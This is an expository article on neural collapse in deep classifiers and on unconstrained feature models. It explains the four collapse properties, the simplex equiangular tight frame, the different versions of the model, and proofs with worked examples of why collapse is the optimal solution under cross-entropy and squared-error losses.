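# Unconstrained feature models as a simplified setting for studying the representations of deep classifiers

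## What happens to the features of a deep classifier late in training?

An unconstrained feature model is a simplified mathematical model of a deep neural network that sorts inputs into classes. It keeps only the last layer or layers of the network and lets the vectors that enter them take any values. Researchers use it mainly to study neural collapse, a highly symmetric pattern that appears inside classifiers when training continues after they classify every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described the pattern and introduced most of the vocabulary for it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

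### Features, losses and the end of training

A deep classifier passes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a stack of layers with adjustable parameters. All the layers except the last form a feature map φ, which turns x into a feature, a vector h = φ(x) of d numbers. The last layer is linear. It has a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, for each of the K classes, and it gives class k the score w_k · h + b_k. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If we stack the weight vectors as the rows of a K by d matrix W and collect the biases in a vector b, the scores are the entries of z = Wh + b. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) give typical values of d in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. A ResNet, a widely used type of image network, has d = 512 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes,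 and d = 2048 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

Training needs labelled examples, here n from each class and N = Kn in all, and a loss that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For an example of class k the cross-entropy loss is

−log( exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the network's probability for the right class. The squared-error loss is ½‖z − y‖², where y is the one-hot vector of the label, with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. For both vectors and matrices, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Practitioners usually add a penalty (λ/2)‖Θ‖², called weight decay, to the average loss to keep all the parameters Θ small. Gradient descent moves the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers this total fastest. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch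 of examples for each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

The training error, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, often reaches zero long before training stops, but the loss remains above zero. Suppose an example belongs to the first of three classes and its scores are (2, 0, 0). The prediction is right, but the cross-entropy is about 0.24, and increasing the scores to (10, 0, 0) reduces it to about 0.0001. Gradient descent can therefore still reduce the loss, so the parameters keep changing. Papyan and colleagues call the period from the first epoch with zero training error onwards the terminal phase of training.

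### Four regularities

Write μ_k for the class mean, the average feature of the n training examples in class k, and μ_G for the average of all N features. The centred class mean is m_k = μ_k − μ_G, and M is the d by K matrix with columns m_1, …, m_K. Two covariance matrices describe how the features spread out. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all the training examples, each compared with the mean of its own class. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of m_k m_kᵀ over the classes. In this notation, neural collapse consists of four trends as training proceeds:

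- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each class shrink onto their mean: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). The centred class means become equally long, ‖m_k‖ − ‖m_j‖ → 0, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(K−1).
- NC3, self-duality. The weight vectors line up with the centred class means, up to one common scale: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0.
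- NC4, nearest class mean. The class with the largest score w_k · h + b_k becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_k‖.

The simplex ETF is easiest to see for K = 3. Take the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). They point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. They also add up to zero. For general K, let the columns of a matrix V be the K unit vectors. Their Gram matrix, the table of all their inner products, is

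VᵀV = (K/(K−1)) (I − (1/K)11ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 the vector of K ones. The diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are −1/(K−1). Four classes give the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than a right angle.

No arrangement can push all the pairs further apart than the simplex does. If K unit vectors have the same cosine c for every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1), with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. The simplex needs K−1 dimensions, and ordinary networks have more than enough feature dimensions when there are few classes. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. Their features have no negative entries, so the angle between two raw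 class means cannot exceed 90 degrees. The angles in the simplex do exceed 90 degrees, so it can appear only after subtracting the global mean μ_G from the class means.

NC3 and NC4 follow from the other two properties if the last layer is optimal for its features. Papyan and colleagues start from a 1990 result of Webb and Lowe: for fixed features, the weights that minimise the squared error are W = (1/K) Mᵀ(Σ_W + Σ_B)†, where † marks the pseudo-inverse, an inverse that ignores directions in which a matrix is zero. Under exact NC1 the term Σ_W vanishes. Since Σ_B = (1/K) MMᵀ, the formula shrinks to W = M†. Under exact NC2 the matrix M stretches all K−1 of its directions by the same factor, so M† is a multiple of Mᵀ, and that is NC3. With the matching bias, the scores then rank the classes by m_k · (h − μ_G). Now expand the distance:

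‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 m_k · (h − μ_G) + ‖m_k‖².

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the class with the nearest mean gets the highest score, which is NC4. Papyan and colleagues proved the same for cross-entropy, using the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches when the features are fixed and linearly separable. NC1 and NC2 are therefore most of what needs explaining.

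### The 2020 measurements

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven standard datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet. They minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the rest. They removed examples from datasets with unequal classes to make the classes equal in size, and did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the best final test error for each of the 21 pairs of dataset and network type. Because some datasets contain wrong labels, they counted the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

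All 21 pairs showed the same trends. The lengths of the centred class means became more alike, as did the lengths of the weight vectors, and the cosines moved closer to −1/(K−1). The distance between the rescaled W and M fell. The share of test images on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero. Much of this happened after the training error had reached zero. Test accuracy also rose over the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 pairs, usually slightly, though *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance.

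This evidence is broad, but it covers only image classification with balanced classes and clean training recipes. The authors remark that a statistician would instead have expected the last layer to be arbitrary and different in each training run, because the network has far more parameters than there are examples.

Later papers mostly track collapse with a few standard numbers, each of which is zero at exact collapse. For NC1 the usual choice is

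(1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It compares the scatter within classes with the separation between them, a ratio of noise to signal. For NC2, Zhu and colleagues measure how far WWᵀ is from the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF, after scaling both to unit size. With P = I − (1/K)11ᵀ, the metric is

‖ WWᵀ/‖WWᵀ‖ − P/√(K−1) ‖.

Replacing WWᵀ with WM gives their NC3 metric, which measures how well the weights and features align. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) applies the NC2 formula to the class means instead of the weights, and measures NC4 as the share of training examples for which the classifier's prediction differs from the class with the nearest mean. Readers comparing numbers across papers have to check which version each paper uses.

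### Why the numbers stop above zero

The arrows in NC1 to NC4 describe limits that no real training run reaches. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, observe that in every empirical paper on the subject, the metrics fall and then plateau at a positive value that depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training settings. Their main explanation is that the deepest layers receive features shaped by earlier layers, and if those features are far from collapsed, one or two more layers cannot rearrange them arbitrarily.

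Finite training time is another limit. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that in a three-layer network with very wide early layers, a small loss together with a small gradient forces the features close to NC1. How close depends on the remaining loss and gradient. Both are usually still nonzero after finitely many steps, so the theorem guarantees only approximate collapse.

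Cross-entropy adds another difficulty because a network can lower it by scaling up the scores without changing the angles. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute the incomplete collapse they find in standard training to this freedom of scale. They measured the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions over which the means spread evenly and equals K−1 for a perfect simplex ETF. A ResNet trained with cross-entropy reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10, but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. Part of their argument is that a network can shrink W and enlarge the features to match, which reduces the penalty on W without changing the scores. This argument holds fully only if weight decay applies to the last layer alone. Ordinary weight decay also applies to the earlier layers, which indirectly limits the size of the features.

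Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, shows how slowly features can collapse late in training. Rupa trained a plain network with five hidden layers on MNIST and measured NC1 with tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), a simpler metric that Tirer and colleagues also favour. Training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10, but under cross-entropy alone the metric was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. When Rupa instead switched from cross-entropy to squared error at epoch 200, the metric fell below 0.01 by about epoch 310. This fits earlier reports, cited in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), that networks trained with squared error collapse in fewer epochs and classify about as well.

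Weight decay also mattered. All of Rupa's runs got below 0.01 at λ = 10⁻⁴ and two smaller values, but all three runs at 5 × 10⁻⁴ stalled near 0.03. Papyan and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ on most of their datasets and saw collapse proceed with a different optimiser and different networks, so this value is not a general threshold.

### A symmetry that the loss does not mention

Both losses depend on the features only through the scores, and neither contains a term for angles or equal lengths. Take three classes whose features have already collapsed to the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a lopsided arrangement with angles of 90, 90 and 180 degrees. Because the points do not lie on one line, a linear layer with a bias can map them exactly to the three one-hot targets, which makes the squared error zero. A linear layer can also separate the three classes, and multiplying its weights by a large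 enough number brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. These features can therefore fit the labels as well as features at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

Papyan and colleagues found a design problem that the simplex ETF solves. Suppose a designer may choose K class vectors of length at most 1, and each feature is its class vector plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. As σ shrinks, the error rate of a linear classifier falls roughly like exp(−β/σ²). The largest possible β is K/(4(K−1)), and only simplex ETFs attain it. This gives a designer a good reason to choose the simplex ETF, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent reaches the same arrangement, because gradient descent on a training set involves no such noise and minimises a different quantity.

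That cause is hard to find in the full network. The feature of an example is the output of many layers, each a linear map followed by a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and changing one parameter in an early layer moves the features of all N examples at once. The loss is a non-convex function of these parameters, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck far from the best solution. Zhu and colleagues call this non-convexity, which they trace to the nonlinear interaction between layers, perhaps the greatest obstacle to a theory. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) begins by noting that the roles of depth, width and data remain an open question even for networks without any nonlinearity. Soon after the discovery of neural collapse, Mixon, Parshall and Pi wrote in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) that "it remains unexplained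 why neural collapse emerges from empirical risk minimization" (minimising the training loss). They proposed leaving out the early layers and treating the features themselves as the unknowns.

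## What is an unconstrained feature model?

In an ordinary network, the feature of the i-th training example of class k is h_ki = φ(x_ki), so the features of different examples move together during training. The unconstrained feature model (UFM), proposed by Mixon and colleagues, differs only in having no φ. The optimiser can directly set each h_ki, a list of d numbers, to any values, separately for each training example.

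### The optimisation problem

Placing the N feature vectors side by side gives a d by N matrix H. The product WH then contains the scores of all the training examples, one column each, before the bias. Training the model means choosing W, H and b together so that the scores fit the labels. Zhu and colleagues use cross-entropy and minimise, over W, H and b,

(1/(Kn)) Σ_k Σ_i ℓ(W h_ki + b, y_k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

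Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y_k is the one-hot vector of class k, and the sums run over all K classes and all n examples in each. The positive numbers λ_W, λ_H and λ_b set the strength of the three penalties. For a ResNet with d = 512 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, W has 5,120 entries and H has 25.6 million.

The first term is the same average loss as in the full network. The model leaves out the earlier layers, so the penalty on H replaces weight decay on their parameters.

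With cross-entropy, the problem has no minimum unless something limits the norms, because scaling up correct scores always lowers the loss. Most versions therefore include a penalty or bound on the norms. "Unconstrained" means only that no network ties the features to the inputs, and Zhu and colleagues use the name even for versions with norm bounds.

### Origin and versions

Several groups had the same idea within months of the discovery of neural collapse. Mixon and colleagues named the model in 2020. They let the feature map be any function from the training set to d-dimensional space, and used squared error with a bias and no penalty. Infinitely many finite pairs of W and H bring the squared error to zero, so they studied which pair gradient descent finds when it starts close to zero.

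Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, considered one feature vector per class and fixed the length of every feature and weight vector at 1. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, let the features lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. They bounded the operator norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

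The other common name comes from Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They "peel off" the top layer and represent everything below it by one variable, H. Instead of adding penalties, they bound two averages:

(1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W and (1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² ≤ E_H,

where n_k is the number of examples in class k. A single feature may be long if others are short, which the unit sphere of Lu and Steinerberger does not allow. The division by n_k gives every class the same weight in the bound, however many examples it has. Kothapalli notes that the name extends to an N-layer-peeled model, in which N counts the layers from the end of the network, and uses "unconstrained features model" for the whole family.

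Two later versions change the restrictions on H. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) kept cross-entropy but removed every penalty and bound. W and H then grow without limit during training, so the analysis concerns the direction in which they grow. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) required every entry of H to be non-negative, as it is after a ReLU.

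| Version | Loss | Limits on W and H | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixon and colleagues | Squared error | None | Yes |
| Lu and Steinerberger | Cross-entropy | Every feature and weight vector has length 1 | No |
| E and Wojtowytsch | Cross-entropy | Feature length at most R, operator norm of W at most 1 | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Cross-entropy and some others | Bounds on average squared lengths | No |
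| Zhu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Penalties on ‖W‖² and ‖H‖² | Yes, with its own penalty |
| Ji and colleagues | Cross-entropy | None | No |
| Hong and Ling | Cross-entropy or squared error | Penalties on ‖W‖² and ‖H‖², and H ≥ 0 | No |

The bias matters most when the features cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues point out that adding the same vector α to every feature and subtracting Wα from the bias leaves the scores unchanged. A bias can therefore offset the global mean that ReLU features inevitably have. In Hong and Ling's version, which has no bias, the best class means form an orthogonal frame, K vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Subtracting their average turns them into a simplex ETF, so the centred means have the same shape as in the original description of neural collapse.

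### Why replace a network with free vectors?

One argument for the model is that large networks can fit almost anything, including random labels. E and Wojtowytsch observe that a network that can produce any chosen features at the N training inputs is as flexible on the training set as the class of all functions. If we ignore penalties, the lowest loss over the network's parameters then equals the lowest loss over H. This part of the argument is exact if the network is that large and no two training inputs are identical. Hong and Ling trace the idea to the universal approximation theorem, which says that wide enough networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

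E and Wojtowytsch note that if the classes lie some positive distance apart, a function that is constant on each class extends smoothly to the whole input space. Collapse therefore does not require an especially irregular function, and a network could produce collapsed features without being able to produce every possible H.

The heuristic step is to assume that training finds what the network can represent. E and Wojtowytsch accept the substitution as a heuristic for studying the minimisers of the loss, but not necessarily for studying how training reaches them. They also give an example in which the assumption fails. Three inputs lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. A small network with one hidden layer can give the outer points equal outputs while making the loss arbitrarily low. But when the network is trained from a particular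 starting point by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, the difference between the outer outputs tends to zero only if the loss weights the point at 1 exactly twice as heavily as the point at −1. The example does not refute the model, because deep networks are much more flexible than this one, but it shows that a network's ability to collapse the classes does not guarantee that training will collapse them.

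A separate argument justifies the penalty on H. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, the length of a feature satisfies

‖h‖ ≤ ‖W_{L−1}‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · ‖x‖,

where W_1 to W_{L−1} are the weight matrices of the earlier layers. This holds because ReLU never lengthens a vector and a matrix W_l stretches a vector by at most ‖W_l‖. If the inputs are bounded, weight decay on the earlier layers therefore limits the features indirectly, and Zhu and colleagues use this fact to defend their objective.

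The inequality is rigorous, but replacing the penalty on the earlier weights with (λ_H/2)‖H‖² is a heuristic, because an upper bound on the features does not determine how large the weights must be to produce a given H. For example, two nearly identical photographs may belong to different classes, and separating their features may take much larger weights than separating the features of two very different photographs. The penalty ‖H‖² is the same in both cases for the same H.

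The two penalties also grow at different rates. Suppose the network has ten earlier layers. Multiplying each of their weight matrices by 2^(1/10), about 1.07, doubles every feature. This increases the squared norm of those weights by only 15% but quadruples ‖H‖². Ji and colleagues cited the mismatch with weight decay as one reason for dropping the penalties. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, make the same criticism and also study a model without penalties. Zhu and colleagues instead compared the two kinds of penalty in real networks.

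### One approximate step

Fang and colleagues combine both arguments in a derivation that clearly shows where the approximation enters. They start with the full network's objective, which is the average loss plus (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the parameters of the earlier layers. If C_1 and C_2 are the values of ‖W‖² and ‖θ‖² at a minimiser of this objective, then the same point also minimises the loss alone under the limits ‖W‖² ≤ C_1 and ‖θ‖² ≤ C_2, because any point within these limits with a lower loss would also have a lower objective.

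Let S be the set of all feature matrices that the earlier layers can produce from the training inputs when ‖θ‖² ≤ C_2. Choosing θ within this limit is equivalent to choosing H from S. Everything so far is exact, but the problem is as hard as before because S depends in a complicated way on the architecture and every training image.

Fang and colleagues then replace S with the much simpler set of all H for which

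Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² ≤ C_2′

for some number C_2′. They say openly that the derivation lacks rigour. The replacement assumes that the earlier layers can move the features in every direction equally easily, and that the only limit is on overall size.

They justify using squared lengths here partly by symmetry, since the features enter the loss only through their products with W, and W already has a limit on its squared length. They also prove that neural collapse does not emerge if the bound on the features uses any other power of the entries, and regard this as partial support for the assumption. But choosing an assumption because it produces the known pattern weakens the model as an explanation of that pattern. E and Wojtowytsch find Euclidean length reasonable for the last layer, since gradient descent and the usual random starting weights treat all directions alike, but they are unsure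 that it describes the limits on the features well.

### A linear network and a matrix factorisation

The unconstrained feature model (UFM) is a two-layer linear network with one-hot inputs. If the training examples are numbered from 1 to N, the input for example j is the one-hot vector e_j of length N. The first layer, with weight matrix H, turns e_j into column j of H, which is the feature of that example. The second layer, W, turns the feature into scores. The penalty on H is therefore ordinary weight decay on the first layer. Garrod and colleagues use the same equivalence for models with more layers, which they describe as deep linear networks with orthogonal inputs.

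The one-hot inputs are all at right angles to each other and equally far apart, so a photograph of a cat is no closer to a photograph of another cat than to one of a truck. Only the labels determine which examples belong together.

The model is also a matrix factorisation problem. The loss depends only on the bias and the product Z = WH, a K by N matrix of scores. Many pairs of W and H give the same Z, because replacing them with WA⁻¹ and AH, for any invertible d by d matrix A, leaves the product unchanged.

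This freedom is one source of non-convexity. In the smallest case, w and h are single numbers and the loss is (wh − 1)². The loss is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is 1 at their midpoint (0, 0). A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so the loss is not convex in w and h together. As a function of the product z = wh, the same loss is the parabola (z − 1)², which is convex. Cross-entropy is also convex in the scores.

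The penalties on W and H can also be expressed in terms of Z. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the non-negative singular values. These values measure how strongly Z acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their sum is the nuclear norm, ‖Z‖_*. If d is at least K, then

min { (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² : WH = Z } = √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_*.

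For single numbers with both λs equal to 1, this means the smallest value of ½(w² + h²) with wh = 6 is 6. The pair (√6, √6) reaches this minimum, while (6, 1) gives 18.5.

Zhu and colleagues prove the general identity in two steps, which are easiest to follow with α = λ_H/λ_W. They first choose

W = α^(1/4) UΣ^(1/2) and H = α^(−1/4) Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ,

adding zero columns to W and zero rows to H if d is larger than necessary. The product is Z, and substituting the two norms gives the right-hand side of the identity. It remains to show that no other factorisation costs less. For any W and H with WH = Z,

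‖Z‖_* = tr(UᵀWHV) ≤ ‖W‖‖H‖ ≤ (1/(2√α)) (‖W‖² + α‖H‖²).

The last inequality says that a geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. Multiplying through by √(λ_W λ_H) gives the claim.

The penalised model therefore has the same minimum value as a problem in Z and b alone:

minimise (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i ℓ(z_ki + b, y_k) + √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_* + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where z_ki is the column of Z for example i of class k. This problem is convex, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. That makes it useful for finding the best solutions of the model, although the equivalence alone does not guarantee that gradient descent on W and H will reach them.

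The identity also shows that the optimal scores Z depend on the penalties only through the product λ_W λ_H. Making λ_W a hundred times larger and λ_H a hundred times smaller changes the relative sizes of W and H but not the best Z. The nuclear norm favours matrices with a few large singular values. For example, singular values of 3 and 4 give the same overall norm ‖Z‖ = 5 as singular values of 5 and 0, but their nuclear norm is 7 rather than 5.

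### No inputs and no test set

None of these forms contains the training images. The best W and H depend on the number and size of the classes, the feature dimension, the loss and the penalties. If these are the same for two datasets, so are the solutions, even if one dataset contains clear handwritten digits and the other random noise. Swapping the labels of two images only swaps two columns of H. Hong and Ling consider the absence of the training data the model's obvious disadvantage, because the model cannot describe how the match between inputs and labels affects collapse. Fang and colleagues argue that the data still enter their version implicitly, through the bound E_H. But E_H is a single number for the whole training set, and the model gives no way to calculate it from the images.

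For the same reason, the model makes no predictions on new data. Classifying a new photograph requires a feature for it, and H contains features only for the N training examples. Mixon and colleagues write that their choice of feature map "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". Even if a real network reaches exactly the H that the model predicts, this doesn't determine its test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many networks can produce the same collapsed features on the training set and still classify new examples very differently.

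## Why is neural collapse the best solution in the model?

The lopsided features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) fit the labels as well as the corners of an equilateral triangle do, but they incur larger penalties on W and H in the unconstrained feature model. Suppose we use squared error with an unpenalised bias, both arrangements reach zero error, and each is shifted and scaled to minimise its total penalty. The total penalty is then 2√(nλ_Wλ_H) for the triangle and (4/√3)√(nλ_Wλ_H), about 15% more, for the lopsided arrangement. For classes of equal size, the simplex ETF has the smallest penalty of any arrangement, and the proof is short once we write the problem in terms of the scores.

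### One best score matrix

If we leave out the bias for now, the convex problem in Z = WH minimizes the average loss plus √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_*, and it has only one solution. For squared error, this follows from strict convexity. If two different matrices were both optimal, their average would have a lower objective value than either, which is impossible.

Cross-entropy needs one more step, because adding the same number to all K scores of an example does not change it. Let P = I − (1/K)11ᵀ, the matrix that subtracts from each column its own average. Replacing Z with PZ leaves the loss as it was. It also lowers the nuclear norm, unless the columns already sum to zero. To see this, note that

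ZᵀZ − (PZ)ᵀ(PZ) = (1/K) Zᵀ11ᵀZ

has no negative eigenvalues. No singular value can therefore grow when we centre the columns, and the sum of their squares falls. So the columns of an optimal Z sum to zero, and among such matrices cross-entropy is strictly convex as well.

### From a matrix to a single number

A unique solution must share every symmetry of its problem. If a rearrangement of Z never changes the objective, it turns an optimal matrix into another optimal matrix. Since there is only one optimal matrix, the rearrangement must leave it unchanged.

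Swapping two examples of the same class exchanges two columns of Z that have the same label. Neither the loss nor the singular values change, so the two columns must be equal. The optimal Z therefore has at most K distinct columns, each repeated n times. Let Z̄ be the K by K matrix that holds one column per class. Repeating every column n times multiplies the singular values by √n, so the problem becomes

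minimise (1/K) Σ_k ℓ(z̄_k, y_k) + c ‖Z̄‖_*, with c = √(n λ_W λ_H).

We can also exchange the names of two classes, which swaps the corresponding rows and columns of Z̄. Classes of equal size have equal weight in the loss, so the objective again stays the same. Therefore every diagonal entry of Z̄ is the same number s, the score of the correct class, and every other entry is the same number t.

Such a matrix multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by s − t, and it multiplies the all-ones vector by s + (K−1)t. The zero-sum vectors fill K−1 dimensions, so

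‖Z̄‖_* = (K−1)|s − t| + |s + (K−1)t|.

Under cross-entropy the columns sum to zero and the last term vanishes. Only the gap g = s − t is left, usually called the logit gap because "logit" is another word for score. The problem is now

minimise log(1 + (K−1)e^(−g)) + c(K−1)|g|.

A negative gap is worse than a gap of zero in both terms. For positive g, setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(e^g + K − 1) = c, and hence

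g = log( (1 − (K−1)c) / c ).

The best gap is positive when Kc < 1. If Kc is 1 or more, the penalty rises at least as fast as the loss falls as the gap grows from zero, so the best gap is zero. The left side of the derivative equation is the probability that the classifier gives to each wrong class, so at the optimum every wrong class has probability c and the correct class has probability 1 − (K−1)c.

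For squared error, write u = s − t and v = s + (K−1)t. The objective splits into

(K−1) · [ (u−1)²/(2K) + c|u| ] + [ (v−1)²/(2K) + c|v| ].

The two brackets contain the same function of one number, which is smallest at 1 − Kc if Kc < 1 and at zero otherwise. When u and v are equal, t = 0, so the correct class gets the score 1 − Kc and all the others get zero. Hong and Ling derive this formula from singular value thresholding, a standard result. The label matrix has K singular values, all equal to √n, and the best Z keeps the matrix's singular vectors but reduces each singular value by N√(λ_Wλ_H).

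### Ten classes with a hundred examples each

Let K = 10, n = 100 and λ_W = λ_H = 0.0005. Then c = √100 × 0.0005 = 0.005 and Kc = 0.05.

Squared error gives a score of 0.95 for the correct class and 0 for each wrong class. Cross-entropy gives a probability of 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the nine wrong classes. The gap between the correct and wrong scores is then log(0.955/0.005) = log 191, or about 5.25, with a score of 4.73 for the correct class and −0.53 for each wrong class.

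If we raise both penalties together, Kc reaches 1 at λ = 0.01, twenty times the value in the example. At this threshold and above, the best solution is W = 0 and H = 0 for both losses. With 5,000 examples per class, as in CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 0.0014. The threshold depends on n because the loss is an average over examples but ‖H‖² is a sum over them. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* states the condition for squared error as λ_Wλ_H ≥ 1/(NK), which is equivalent to Kc ≥ 1.

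### Reading off the geometry

The best scores are now known, and what remains is to recover the features and weights behind them. The proof of the nuclear-norm identity gave one cheapest factorisation of Z. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, record that all the others differ from it only by a matrix R with orthonormal columns:

W = α^(1/4) UΣ^(1/2)Rᵀ and H = α^(−1/4) RΣ^(1/2)Vᵀ, with α = λ_H/λ_W as before.

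R only rotates the whole configuration in feature space, so it drops out of all inner products. Set r = √(nλ_H/λ_W). For the matrices Z̄ found above, the inner products are

- w_k · w_l = r Z̄_kl between two weight vectors,
- w_k · h_lj = Z̄_kl between a weight vector and a feature, and
- h_ki · h_lj = Z̄_kl / r between two features.

NC1 follows by expanding the distance between two features of the same class:

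‖h_ki − h_kj‖² = (Z̄_kk − 2Z̄_kk + Z̄_kk)/r = 0.

For NC2, the Gram matrix of the class means is Z̄/r. Under cross-entropy Z̄ = g(I − (1/K)11ᵀ), which is the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF up to scale. The means already sum to zero, so they need no centring. NC3 takes one more expansion:

‖w_k − r h_ki‖² = rZ̄_kk − 2rZ̄_kk + rZ̄_kk = 0.

Each weight vector is therefore r times the feature of its class.

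In the example, r = 10. The cross-entropy solution has features of length 0.69 and weight vectors of length 6.88, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two classes. The two penalties are equal at the optimum, λ_W‖W‖² = λ_H‖H‖², so the weight vectors are longer because there are ten of them and a thousand features.

### The theorem for cross-entropy

Theorem 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states the result for cross-entropy with a bias. It assumes that all classes have n examples, that d ≥ K, and that the objective penalises W, H and b. Every global minimiser then satisfies the following:

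- the weight vectors have equal length and form a simplex ETF,
- h_ki = √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) w_k for every example i of every class k,
- the class means sum to zero, and
- all entries of b are equal, and they are zero if λ_b > 0.

The bias has no influence on the geometry, since adding one number to all the scores does not change cross-entropy.

Their proof does not go through the convex problem. It starts from the inequality

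ℓ(z, y_k) ≥ log( 1 + (K−1) exp( (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠k} (z_j − z_k) ) ),

which is an equality only when all the wrong classes have the same score. A straight line that touches the right-hand side from below then gives a bound that is linear in the scores, and summing it over the training set leaves inner products between weights and features. For a given ‖W‖², these inner products can lower the bound only so far. They reach the limit only if every feature is the same multiple of its class's weight vector and the features sum to zero across classes. Together with equal wrong-class scores, these conditions leave only the simplex ETF.

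The formula for g shows that when the penalties are large enough that Kc ≥ 1, all the weights and features are zero, so the angles between them are undefined. The theorem therefore needs a qualification, because it sets no upper limit on the penalties. The same qualification applies to *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, which describes collapse under cross-entropy as holding for all penalty values.

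### Why squared error depends on the bias

Without a bias, the squared-error solution is Z̄ = (1 − Kc)I. Its off-diagonal entries are zero, so the class means form an orthogonal frame instead of a simplex ETF. Tirer and Bruna also derive this from the singular values of the matrix of class means. They insert the best W for given features, and the objective becomes a sum with one term for each singular value σ:

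λ_W/(2(σ² + Kλ_W)) + nλ_Hσ²/2.

All K terms are the same function, so all K singular values are equal at the optimum. The square Gram matrix therefore has equal eigenvalues, which makes it a multiple of the identity. In the example, the minimum lies at σ² = 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095, which is also the squared length of each feature.

The difference between the losses comes from the all-ones direction. The one-hot targets have an average of 1/K in every entry, and squared error penalizes any deviation from this average. With no bias, the features and weights must produce this common part, which takes a K-th direction. Cross-entropy does not depend on the common part of the scores, so its solution does not use that direction.

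A free bias supplies the common part without adding a penalty. In the split objective it replaces (v − 1)² with (v + Kb − 1)², where b is the common entry of the bias vector. Choosing v = 0 and b = 1/K makes the whole second bracket zero. The first bracket still gives u = 1 − Kc, so Z̄ becomes (1 − Kc)(I − (1/K)11ᵀ), a simplex ETF. Tirer and Bruna prove both this case and the case without a bias.

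With the free bias, the outputs in the example are 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for the others, the same as the cross-entropy probabilities. They match because the derivative of either loss with respect to the scores is the output minus the label, divided by N, where "output" means the probabilities in the case of cross-entropy. At the optimum, this derivative has to cancel the derivative of the nuclear norm, which has the same size for both losses.

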